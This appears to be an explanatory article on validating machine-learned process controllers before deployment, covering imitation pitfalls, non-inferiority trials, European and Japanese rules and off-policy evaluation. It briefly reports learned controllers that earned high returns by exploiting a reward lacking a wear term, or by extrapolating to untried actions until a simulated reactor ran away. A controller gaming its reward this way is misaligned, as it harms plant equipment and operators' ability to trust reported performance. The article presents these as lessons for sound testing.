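# Validating machine-learned industrial controllers before deployment when no labelled control history exists

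## The problem: judging a controller that has never run

An industrial controller sets how far a valve opens, how fast a pump runs or how much heat a vessel receives, and revises the setting every few seconds or minutes as new measurements arrive. Human operators and fairly simple automatic devices do most of this work. With machine learning, engineers fit the control rule to stored plant data, or let an algorithm find it by trial and error, usually on a model of the plant, instead of writing it themselves. Before such a controller goes into service, someone has to show that it will do at least as well as whatever runs the process now, without letting it control equipment that can overheat, flood or spoil a week's production. Developers of most machine-learned software can test it against examples with known right answers, but plants seldom have records that mark past control actions as right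 or wrong.

### What a controller does

A simple control task involves a measurement, such as a temperature; a set point, which is the target value for that measurement; and a manipulated variable, which the controller can change directly, such as a valve opening. The controller compares the measurement with the set point and adjusts the manipulated variable to bring the two together. Engineers call this *closed-loop* operation because each adjustment affects the process and so changes the measurements the controller receives next.

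A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. One valve sets the reflux, the condensed top product that flows back down the column, and another sets the steam to the reboiler, the heater at the base. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, uses the conventional pairing, in which reflux controls the top temperature and reboiler steam controls the bottom one. Suppose operators adjust both valves by hand and the owner wants a learned controller to take over, as happened at a column belonging to the Japanese firm ENEOS Materials. The operators are the *incumbent controller* and the learned one is the *candidate controller*.

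Even in automated plants, the existing controller is often a human operator. Operators still largely handle start-ups, shutdowns and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another), according to Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. In 1993 David Ender, president of Techmation, said a typical plant ran more than 30% of its automatic controllers by hand, according to the International Society of Automation (ISA). Elsewhere, the existing controller is a set of fixed rules, such as one that sets the number of chillers to run based on the building's temperature.

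The existing automatic controller is most often a PID controller, which moves a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in which 97% of the regulatory loops, those that hold a variable at its set point, used PID. Model predictive control is more elaborate, using an explicit model of the process to predict the effects of possible moves and choosing among them by optimisation.

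### Policy, reward and return

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, apply to all these incumbents. A *policy* is the rule that turns the plant's present condition into an action. The column's operators have one too, although nobody has written it down and it probably differs between shifts. A *reward* is a number that rates a single step, for example high when both temperatures sit near their set points and low when they do not. The *return* adds up the rewards from a given moment onward, usually with later ones counting for less:

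G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Chan and colleagues use γ = 0.9 for a simulated reactor with a decision every half hour, so a reward five hours away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scheme with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.

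Someone has to choose the reward, and it won't measure anything they leave out. The reward for the simulated reactor had no term for equipment wear, and one version of the controller earned high returns while changing the coolant temperature by more than 4 K at a typical half-hourly step, which few plant managers would accept.

### Four ways the record can fall short

A *labelled control history* is a log (the plant's stored time series) that records each situation, the action somebody took, and a trusted measure of how good that action was. For the column, it would contain temperatures and flows, both valve positions, and a reliable assessment of the resulting product, any of which can be missing.

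**Records of control actions are often incomplete.** *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) notes that a plant's historian, the database that holds its log, typically stores the measurement, set point, controller output and operating mode, but often not the controller's own settings. Manual actions are recorded less well. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing the unexpected* that plants log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that an earlier study of a gas producer had difficulty because of how the company had recorded them. If an operator turns a handwheel in the yard, the log may have no entry for it.

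**Outcomes are recorded late or not at all.** Laboratories often test product quality once per eight-hour shift or once a day (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*). If operators can adjust the column's valves in any minute, one test per shift covers 480 minutes of decisions. A *soft sensor*, a model that estimates purity from temperatures and flows, can fill the gaps. But fitting one requires laboratory results, and Lawrence and colleagues name the shortage of these results as the main difficulty.

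**Control logs record outcomes, but nobody knows what the best actions would have been.** *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains that engineers can score a log afterwards with any reward function. The score covers only the actions that were taken. In the reactor study, the log held 100 start-ups, with an average total reward of 10,414 and a best of 12,327. The learned controller later reached a median of 13,464 in simulation. An assessor with only the log might have taken 12,327 for the highest achievable reward. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, and it complicates any acceptance test.

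**The line is new.** It has no log, and no incumbent to match either, unless a similar line runs elsewhere.

These gaps often occur together. A hand-operated column with a daily laboratory sample has at least the second and third, and perhaps the first.

Several kinds of evidence can stand in for the missing labels. Off-policy evaluation uses the log to estimate how the candidate would have performed, provided the log has *overlap*, meaning that it contains the actions the candidate would take in the situations where it would take them. Experts can score stretches of the log. Control theory provides tests of stability and response that do not require judging product quality. A simulator, which models the plant using physics, data or both, lets the candidate run in closed loop without risk to the plant. Benchmark experiments show how often offline methods pick good controllers, using problems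 where researchers can measure how well each controller performs. Trials on the working plant can start by recording the candidate's outputs without sending them to the valves. The statistics of rare failures limit how much a trial without failures can prove.

| What is missing | Estimates from logs | Expert scoring | Control-theoretic tests on records | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | No, unless engineers can reconstruct them | Of results, not of actions | Only those that use measurements alone | Yes, but hard to check against the log |
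| Outcomes | Only with a substitute, such as a soft sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes, but predicted quality is hard to check |
| Best action | Yes, given overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All history | No | Of simulated runs only | No | Yes, from physics or a similar line |

Plant trials remain possible in all four cases, although slow laboratory results lengthen them.

### Why agreement with past actions is not a test

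Even when a log includes actions, the ordinary machine-learning test can't show whether a candidate controller improves on the incumbent. The test gives the candidate each situation from a held-out part of the log and counts how often its action matches the recorded one. An exact copy of the incumbent, mistakes included, would get a full score, while any improvement would lose marks for differing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving methods, lists the same defect in its field, where scores computed on recorded drives often penalise valid alternatives.

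Suppose the column's top temperature rises by 0.02 °C a minute as the cooling water warms. Whenever it reaches 1 °C above the set point, the operator opens the reflux valve one notch, which lowers the temperature by 1 °C. The operator therefore acts once every 50 minutes. A candidate that only repeats the last valve position agrees with the log in the other 49 minutes and scores 98%. It also appears to follow the operator's moves, because the test gives it the recorded position every minute. In closed loop it repeats its own last position, so the valve never moves, and after 100 minutes the temperature leaves a permitted band of 2 °C.

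A second candidate opens the valve at 0.96 °C instead of 1 °C. On the log, it disagrees with the operator in the two minutes before each move, so it scores 96%, which is lower than the useless first candidate. In closed loop, however, it holds the column slightly closer to the set point than the operator does.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the first candidate's fault the copycat problem. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate experts on six simulated robot tasks. Each network received two successive observations, from which it could infer the expert's previous action. On all six tasks, the network's actions were easier to predict from its own earlier actions than the expert's were from theirs, and some simulated runners never started to move. Process logs seem likely to produce the same fault,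 because valves stand still most of the time and their positions are usually among the inputs.

A candidate that has learned more than repetition must still handle the consequences of its own errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that a learned policy influences the inputs it later receives, which breaks the usual assumption that test data resemble training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a policy with error rate ε on the expert's situations can therefore make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. At each step there is a chance ε of a first mistake, after which the policy may face conditions that no training example covers and go wrong at every remaining step. With ε at 2% and T at 50, the worst-case bound is 50 mistakes, one at every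 step, whereas a naive reading of the test score would predict one in the whole run. In a milder example that they cite, a predictor receives its own previous output instead of the correct one, and their formula gives about 15 mistakes in 50 steps.

A process engineer may object that columns mostly settle back after a small disturbance. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra cost does grow only in proportion to T. But the ε in that result is the error rate in the situations the candidate itself brings about, which cannot be measured from the incumbent's log.

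A stable process doesn't guarantee safety either. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that vary smoothly, as valve openings do. They constructed processes in which disturbances die away exponentially fast, yet the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator grow exponentially with the length of the run. In their numerical experiment, doing nothing ended up better than every learned policy. These are deliberately hard cases, and the difficulty goes away if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. But a well-run column tends to produce months of data near one operating point.

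Self-driving research has measured how far the two kinds of score diverge. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for driving systems on recorded data and in interactive simulation. Distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven systems, where a dependable error measure would come near −1. A score based on the consequences of the planned path, such as collisions, leaving the road and progress made, reached 0.90 across eight systems. The samples are tiny and results for cars may not carry over to columns, but the difference between the two measures is large. Even the better score misranked some systems. The one with the best safety marks ranked third on recorded data but fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove too slowly.

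It therefore makes sense to judge a controller by the consequences of its actions. If the log records outcomes, engineers can fit a model that predicts what follows each action, then check its predictions on unseen records. This is a better test, but it can also mislead. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an existing rule-based controller that took many of the same actions throughout the data. The actions changed so rarely that the prediction model often made no use of them and still scored well.

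Steege, Hartmann and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Neural Controllers for Dynamic Processes without Exploration*, had a similar problem at a German waste incinerator. The existing controller always responded to the same state with the same action, so two models of the reward could fit its log equally well and lead to completely different controllers. When they ran a candidate trained on the log alone, steam output stayed more than 15% off target and they had to stop the trial. A version trained with added examples that gave untried actions a low reward deviated from the target by 1.45% on average, against 1.61% for the existing PID controller.

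The reactor study by Chan and colleagues isolates the effect most clearly. Their model predicted returns on held-out start-ups with an R² of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. A controller that chose the action with the highest predicted return failed in 13 of 15 simulated start-ups. In those runs it drove the coolant to its 400 K limit, although no logged start-up had gone above 344.4 K, and the reactor went into thermal runaway. A second controller, which also penalised actions whose predicted return was uncertain, failed in none of the 15 runs. Both controllers used the same five fitted models, so they had the same held-out score.

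## Acceptance criteria: what "at least as good" means

A controller can score well on held-out records and still fail in closed loop, so an acceptance test has to measure what happens to the plant. Before the candidate controller runs, the owner must define "at least as good as the operators" in writing, specifying the quantities to measure, the period to compare against and the pass mark.

Engineers normally commission a new control system (test it before hand-over) by comparing its responses with a list of outputs approved beforehand, as the control engineer Bill Mueller explains in Automation World's *Validating Automation Machine Learning Models* (2022). For example, the tester checks that the pump stops when a high-level switch trips. The source that determines the right answer is the test's *oracle*, which can be a design document, a user requirement or an experienced engineer. A learned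 controller for a distillation column has no list of approved outputs, because nobody can write down the right reflux valve position for every combination of twenty temperatures and flows.

Mueller points out that engineers already accept PID loops without a full list of correct outputs. They disturb the loop and watch for oscillation or a response in the wrong direction. To make this less dependent on a trained eye, he recommends several overlapping "weak oracles", checks that can expose a fault but can't prove an output correct. One is metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the inputs change. On the column, for example, a 10% rise in feed alone shouldn't lead the controller to cut the steam. Another check compares the controller with an independent model of the same process. Both can catch gross faults before the controller operates any valves, but a controller that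 uses 2% more steam than the operators would probably pass them. Detecting that difference requires measuring steam use under both the controller and the operators.

### What to measure, and against what

Plants already track several suitable quantities, and a poor controller can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | How engineers compute it | How a poor controller can score well |
|---|---|---|
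| Deviation from set point | Mean squared difference between measurement and set point | It moves the valve constantly and wears it out |
| Off-specification product | Share of tonnes that fail the laboratory test | It purifies more than necessary, at a cost in steam |
| Energy per tonne | Steam or power used, divided by saleable tonnes | It runs so close to the purity limit that a small upset spoils the product |
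| Alarms | Count per day, with alarm limits unchanged | It holds back throughput, so the column is never under strain |
| Operator interventions | Overrides and switch-offs per week | Managers have told the operators to leave it alone |

Engineers often call the first measure the variance around the set point, which can mislead. For measurements y and a fixed set point r,

mean of (y − r)² = variance of y + (mean of y − r)².

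A column that stays exactly 1 °C below its set point has zero variance but may make the wrong product all day, so the test should use the whole left-hand side.

The owner also has to decide in advance how to combine the measures. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a controller that is unacceptably worse. If the owner runs five independent tests and accepts the candidate if it passes any one of them, a controller that is unacceptably worse on all five will be accepted 23% of the time. Requiring a pass on every measure prevents this but also rejects many good candidates. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all of them only 59% of the time. It seems sensible to name one or two main measures and give the rest looser limits.

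The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the incumbent's performance on the same measures over a stated period. One summer month is not enough for a column whose cooling water temperature varies with the seasons. A full year covers the seasons but may include a shutdown, a fouled heat exchanger or a change of feedstock, so before seeing the candidate's results, the owner has to decide what to exclude. A new line has no baseline, so its pass mark has to come from the design specification or a similar line's performance.

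Even a full year of data can mislead if the product mix changes. Suppose the column makes two grades, and its yield, the share of feed that becomes saleable product, is 94% on grade A and 88% on grade B under the operators. They run each grade on half the days and so average 91%. The candidate gets 93.5% on A and 87% on B, which is worse on both. But if 80% of its trial days are grade A days, it averages 92.2% and appears to beat the operators by more than a percentage point. The remedy is to compare the candidate with the operators within each grade, and within each season if the trial is long enough.

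### The non-inferiority rule

A trial of a few weeks gives only an estimate of the difference between two controllers. The usual way to allow for this, familiar from drug trials, is to fix a *non-inferiority margin* M, the largest shortfall against the incumbent that the owner will still accept. Let d be the candidate's average minus the incumbent's, on a measure where higher is better. (For energy use or off-specification product, the sign is reversed.) The lower confidence limit for the true difference is

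L = d − t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the day-to-day standard deviations under the two controllers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days, and t is about 1.7 for a one-sided 95% limit. The owner accepts the candidate only if L is greater than −M.

Suppose the column runs a single grade and takes in 200 tonnes of feed a day. The owner will tolerate a loss of one tonne of product a day, so M is 0.5 percentage points of yield. Over 20 days each, the operators average 92.0% and the candidate 92.4%, and daily yield has a standard deviation of 2 points under both. The difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of 2 × √(2/20) = 0.63, so the lower limit is 0.4 − 1.69 × 0.63 = −0.67. That is below −0.5, so the candidate fails despite its higher average, because the data are still compatible with a loss of more than one tonne a day. With the same averages over 60 days each, the limit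 would be about −0.2 and the candidate would pass.

An ordinary significance test is the wrong acceptance criterion because a shorter or noisier trial is more likely to produce a result of "no significant difference", even when the candidate is worse. If a candidate comes out a full point worse after ten days on each controller, with a standard error of 0.89, the difference is far from statistically significant, and it would be truthful to report "no significant difference". Under the non-inferiority rule, a short, noisy trial makes it harder for the candidate to pass.

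The price is time. If the two controllers are in truth equally good, the number of days that each needs for an 80% chance of a pass is

n = 2s²(1.645 + 0.842)²/M²,

which comes to about 198 days in this example. Doubling the margin to 1 point cuts it to about 50. Both figures treat the days as independent, and since neighbouring days in a plant tend to resemble each other, a real trial would need longer. An owner under pressure will be tempted to widen the margin once the results are in. After a limit of −0.67, a margin of 0.7 can look reasonable, which is why the margin has to come from the cost of a shortfall and be on paper first.

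### Limits that no average can offset

Averages can hide a dangerous event almost completely. Suppose that over a 720-hour month, the column's top temperature deviates from the set point by an average of 0.4 °C under the operators. Under the candidate controller, the deviation averages 0.26 °C for 718 hours, but then the temperature climbs 15 °C too high for two hours, which on a real column might lift a relief valve. Those two hours raise the candidate's monthly average by only 0.04 °C, to 0.30 °C, which is still well below the operators' average.

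Safety limits therefore need their own rule. The owner lists the limits on pressure, temperature and level that the process must never cross, and a single crossing fails the candidate, however good its average yield and steam use. The list should also limit how far a valve may move in one step, because those averages don't reflect wear. Passing this test is weak evidence about rare events. Functional safety standards set failure-rate targets for such events, and a trial lasting weeks is too short to check them.

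### Europe's draft rules for medicines

European medicines regulators have drafted rules that would make several of these choices compulsory. *Annex 22* would supplement the European guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspectorates, worked on the draft with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). It would not cover a petrochemical column, but it could well cover a learned controller on a reactor that makes a drug's active ingredient.

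Clause 1 covers machine-learned models with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static (their parameters are frozen after training) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Models that keep learning in service, such as a controller that retrains itself each night on new plant data, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A controller trained by reinforcement learning can meet both conditions if engineers freeze it and make it always take its highest-ranked action instead of drawing one at random. Engineers can still update a frozen controller, but clause 10.1 requires the manufacturer to document each change and either retest the controller or justify not doing so.

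Several clauses require the test to be defined in advance. Under 3.1 and 3.2, the manufacturer describes the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and divides them into subgroups where relevant. Under 4.2, a process expert defines the acceptance criteria, which may differ between subgroups, and the manufacturer approves them before testing begins. Clause 7.2 requires an approved plan that includes how to calculate each metric, and 7.3 requires a justification for any departure from the plan and any excluded test data.

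Comparing results by subgroup has exposed one fault that item-by-item review missed. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing deviations. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. When they compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one packaging site had never received a "high". The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it scored events low when words such as "sterile" were missing.

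Clause 4.3, "No decrease", comes closest to addressing what "at least as good" means. It requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the manufacturer has to know that performance. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, objects that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. The baseline is easier to measure for control than for the paperwork Drapeau mostly has in mind, because the process historian records temperatures and steam flows no matter who moved the valves. For product quality, the baseline may still rest on one laboratory sample a day.

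Read strictly, "no decrease" also means a margin of zero. A candidate exactly as good as the operators would then pass a one-sided 95% test only 5% of the time, however long the trial. On the example column, a candidate that was truly 0.4 points better would need about 309 days on each controller to have an 80% chance of passing. A looser reading would compare only the averages and ignore the uncertainty, but that is hard to reconcile with clause 5.2, which requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence". The draft has no rule for combining the two clauses. The obvious fix would be a small, justified margin.

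### Verified labels in a plant that has none

Clause 5.3 is harder to apply to controllers. It requires manufacturers to verify the labels on their test data by a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, such as independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The drafters seem to have had classifiers in mind, since their example metrics are for accepting or rejecting products. Several inspectors can re-examine a vial that a camera system rejected, but they can't check a controller's decision to open a reflux valve to 43% in the same way. Whether 43% was right depends on how the column would have behaved at other settings, such as 40% or 46%, which were not tried at that moment.

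The manufacturer can use the outcome as the label, since a laboratory purity result is the kind of evidence the clause names. But the logged results reflect the operators' actions, and there are no results for the candidate's actions until it has controlled the process. The "test data" therefore come from a plant trial instead of being available before it. They still satisfy clause 6.1, which requires test data not used in development, because the manufacturer collects them after training ends.

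A simulator could provide outcomes without risk to the product, but clause 5.6 advises against generated test data and labels and requires full justification for any use of them. A manufacturer who relies on simulated runs must therefore first show that the simulator is accurate, which again requires plant data. Purity estimates from a soft sensor probably count as generated labels too, although the clause mentions only generative AI as an example.

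Independent experts fit the wording of 5.3 well, provided they agree with one another about what good control looks like.

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 allow advisory operation, in which a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer may then test the model less, but must monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. This is practical for a controller that proposes a new set point each hour, but a controller that adjusts a valve every minute would require 1,440 reviews a day.

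These clauses may change. The public consultation, which ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions on EMA's page for the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, include how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and how manufacturers should validate adaptive ones, so the exclusion of controllers that keep learning is open to revision. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

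### Japan's guidelines for plant safety

Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), written for petroleum and chemical plants, vary the amount of evidence with the risk. Three government bodies, responsible for industry, fire safety and labour, issued the second edition in March 2021 as the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. One plant owner had told the Council that, without a proper reliability assessment, it would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI.

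The assessment works down through three layers. *Quality in use* is what the whole system must achieve, including its operators and conventional safety devices. *External quality* is what the learned component must deliver for the system to achieve this. The owner sets two levels for external quality, one for risk avoidance (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1) and one for performance (0, 1 or 2). Those levels determine whether *internal quality* must reach level 1, 2 or 3. Internal quality covers the development data, the model, and how engineers implement and maintain it.

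The Council illustrates the method with a system that warns of developing faults. Risk avoidance at 0.1 and performance at 1 lead to internal quality level 1, which requires developers to sample normal operation thoroughly but makes data from abnormal conditions optional. An owner who applied the same requirement to a controller could meet it without any data from upsets, when a bad control action does the most harm.

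The Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) shows the method applied to a learned controller. Example 5-2 comes from the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business is now ENEOS Materials. The controller uses reinforcement learning to propose settings for a distillation process, and operators decide whether to apply them. The companies wanted the controller to match manual operation and then save energy without loss of quality.

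| Type | What the whole system must achieve | What the learned component must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never bring about conditions beyond the equipment's safe operating specifications | Keep its outputs within the corresponding range |
| Risk avoidance | Give stable output under varied conditions | Predict operating settings with at least a set accuracy |
| Performance | Use energy more efficiently than before | Propose settings that keep energy-efficiency indicators above a set level |

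Yokogawa and JSR trained the controller on data from a process simulator and listed the past year of data from the real equipment as test data. The split has merit because the test data were not used in training, come from the real column, and cover every season.

A year of records can't test all three criteria equally well. Engineers can test the first by feeding in each recorded situation and checking that the output stays in range, but this covers only situations that arose under the existing control. For the second, if accuracy means closeness to the settings that operators chose, the test favours controllers that imitate the operators, which is defensible only where the aim is to match manual operation. The records can't test the third criterion. They give a baseline for the column's energy use under the existing control, but how much it would have used under the candidate depends on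 how the column responds to the candidate's settings. The published summary also gives no figures for the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how demanding they were.

A companion example, from ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, adds a target of nearly zero alarms from disturbances and requires the component to signal when conditions fall outside its training range. It also converts production and energy efficiency into a single sum of money. This settles how to weigh one measure against another, but it lets a gain in output offset a loss elsewhere, so the example rightly keeps its equipment limits separate.

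### Legal duties and official advice

For most other plants in the European Union, the duties depend on whether the controller performs a safety function. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January (IBF Solutions). According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing company, considers it unclear whether the phrase covers only components that learn in service or also those whose training ended before delivery. The answer determines whether a frozen controller with a safety function must have an outside assessment.

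The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both laws, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. One of these requirements, in Article 9 of the AI Act, is to test the system before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This is the same practice as fixing a margin before the trial, although the article lets the developer choose the numbers.

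Many learned controllers will be exempt from these duties. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a system that serves only efficiency generally does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. A controller that trims steam use behind independent interlocks has a good case for exemption, but the case is much weaker for one whose mistakes could over-pressurise a vessel.

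Government advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment, applies more widely but has no legal force. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a given use justifies those risks, set up governance and assurance, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. The plant owner still chooses the measures, baseline and margin.

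## Estimating performance from logs

The non-inferiority rule compares the candidate's average with the incumbent's, but before any trial only the incumbent has one. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate the candidate's average from the log, without running the candidate on the plant. Researchers developed most of the methods for medical treatment, advertising and recommendation systems, where the logs differ from a plant's in ways that matter a great deal.

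### Reweighting the records

The quantity to estimate is the candidate's *value* J, its average return over many runs in which it chooses every action.

The log contains only runs in which the incumbent controller chose the actions. *Importance sampling* uses these runs to estimate how the new controller would perform, by weighting some records more heavily than others.

For example, the operators of the distillation column might set the reflux valve to 38, 40 or 42% each morning, with the day's yield as the reward. When the feed is normal and the cooling water is warm, they choose 38% with probability 0.1, 40% with probability 0.8 and 42% with probability 0.1. The candidate controller would always choose 42%. Of 1,000 such days in the log, about 100 have the valve at 42%. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the rest get zero. The weighted total of the yields divided by 1,000 is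 therefore approximately the average yield of the 42% days. If the candidate instead chose 40% and 42% with equal probability, the 40% days would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the 42% days a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

When a run contains several decisions, the ratios multiply. In the form that Bloor and colleagues give for process engineers, the estimate from M recorded runs is

Ĵ = (1/M) Σₘ Gₘ × Πₜ [c(uₜ | xₜ) / b(uₜ | xₜ)],

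where Gₘ is the return of run m, and c(u | x) and b(u | x) are the probabilities that the candidate and the incumbent choose action u in situation x.

This average converges on the true value as the number of runs grows, under conditions that *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) states formally. There must be overlap, meaning that b is positive wherever c is. The incumbent's choices must depend only on what the log records, plus pure chance. The plant must behave as it did when the log was made, and b must be known. Nobody knows b for human operators, so engineers estimate it from the same log, which adds another source of error. Every run also needs a return, which may be missing at a plant with one laboratory sample a day.

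A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by M. This makes the estimate much steadier but adds some bias when the log is short.

### Predicting the value

*Fitted Q evaluation* uses a prediction model instead of weights. Q(x, u) is the expected return if the valve goes to u in situation x and the candidate makes every later decision. Engineers start with a rough guess for Q and update it using each record in the log. Suppose one record shows the valve at 40%, a reward of 0.9 and a top temperature of 78.4 °C at the next step. At 78.4 °C the candidate would choose 42%, and the current guess for that choice is 8.0. With γ = 0.9, the updated estimate for the recorded step is 0.9 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 8.1. The engineers fit a new model to all the updated estimates and repeat the process until the estimates settle. The candidate's value is the average of Q over the starting situations,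 using the candidate's own first action in each.

No weight can explode here, but the 8.0 may be a guess about something that never happened. If the log has no record of 42% at 78.4 °C, the model extrapolates, and each round of fitting copies the extrapolated figure into the targets for earlier steps. The method therefore assumes that the model is accurate for the candidate's actions, which the log may give no means of checking. The first incinerator controller of Steege and colleagues failed for this reason. (Engineers can also fit a model of the plant itself and run the candidate on that, which makes it a simulator.)

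The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction q̂ and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision,

Ĵ = average of [ q̂(x, c) + (c(u | x) / b(u | x)) × (r − q̂(x, u)) ],

where q̂(x, c) is the predicted reward for the candidate's choice.

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 95% at a valve setting of 42%, but yield averaged 94% on the 100 days, out of 1,000 logged, when operators used that setting. Each of those days has a weight of 10, so the average correction over all 1,000 days is −1 point and the doubly robust estimate is 94%. If the engineers misjudge the operators' habits and put the probability of choosing 42% at 0.125 instead of 0.1, the weight falls to 8. Plain importance sampling then gives a yield of 75.2%, while the doubly robust estimate is 94.2%. The doubly robust estimate converges on the right answer if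 either the model or the probabilities are right, and small errors in both have little effect on it.

The doubly robust estimator can't create overlap, though. If the logs contain no 42% days, it has no data with which to correct the model, and its estimate is the model's 95%. Taufiq (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that even when there is some overlap, this estimator also becomes very noisy if the two policies differ widely, because it still uses the ratios as weights.

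### An incumbent that never varies

Most automatic controllers respond to the same situation with the same action every time. If the incumbent always sets the valve to 40% in a given situation and the candidate would set it to 42%, every record of that situation has weight zero. In a run of many steps, one such disagreement gives the whole run a weight of zero.

When no logged records match a candidate controller, the formula returns zero, which can be mistaken for an estimate. A yield of zero is at least obviously absurd. But Bloor and colleagues write their version in costs to be minimised, so such a candidate would appear to run the plant at zero cost.

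Overlap requires different actions in the *same* situation. A lack of it is easy to miss in the log of a working PID loop, because the log contains many different valve positions. A position of 42% may appear thousands of times, but the controller used it when the column was warm and used 40% when it was cooler.

Some variation in the incumbent's actions may still be too little to evaluate a candidate over many consecutive decisions. If the operators in the earlier example, who choose 38, 40 and 42% with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, decided every minute, a single matching record would still have a weight of 10. But if the candidate would hold 42% for ten minutes, the chance that the operators did the same is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and a matching run would have a weight of ten billion. A year contains 52,560 separate ten-minute periods, so a match would occur about once every 190,000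 years on average.

A candidate that mostly agrees with the incumbent is easier to assess. Suppose that each minute the incumbent chooses 40% with probability 0.8 and 42% with probability 0.1, and that the candidate would choose 42% in one minute out of ten and 40% in the other nine. The chance that the incumbent matches the candidate for ten minutes is 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or about 1.3%, so a year's log has some 700 matching periods. That may be enough for a fast pressure loop, but not for a column that takes hours to settle. The chance of a match over an hour, with six such departures, is about six in a trillion. Namkoong and colleagues report the same limit in simulated medical data, where the incumbent took the best action 85% of the time and overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

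A low *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w are the weights. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes this as an established check for weak overlap and tests whether it can rank estimates by risk before anyone relies on them. An engineer can compute it in a minute, and it should be reported with every off-policy estimate.

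Bloor and colleagues consider off-policy evaluation valuable for plants, which have plenty of historical data and good reasons not to try out controllers live. They call the area underexplored, but judge that its methods need further development before process engineers can use them robustly. Deterministic controllers are one of the two reasons they give.

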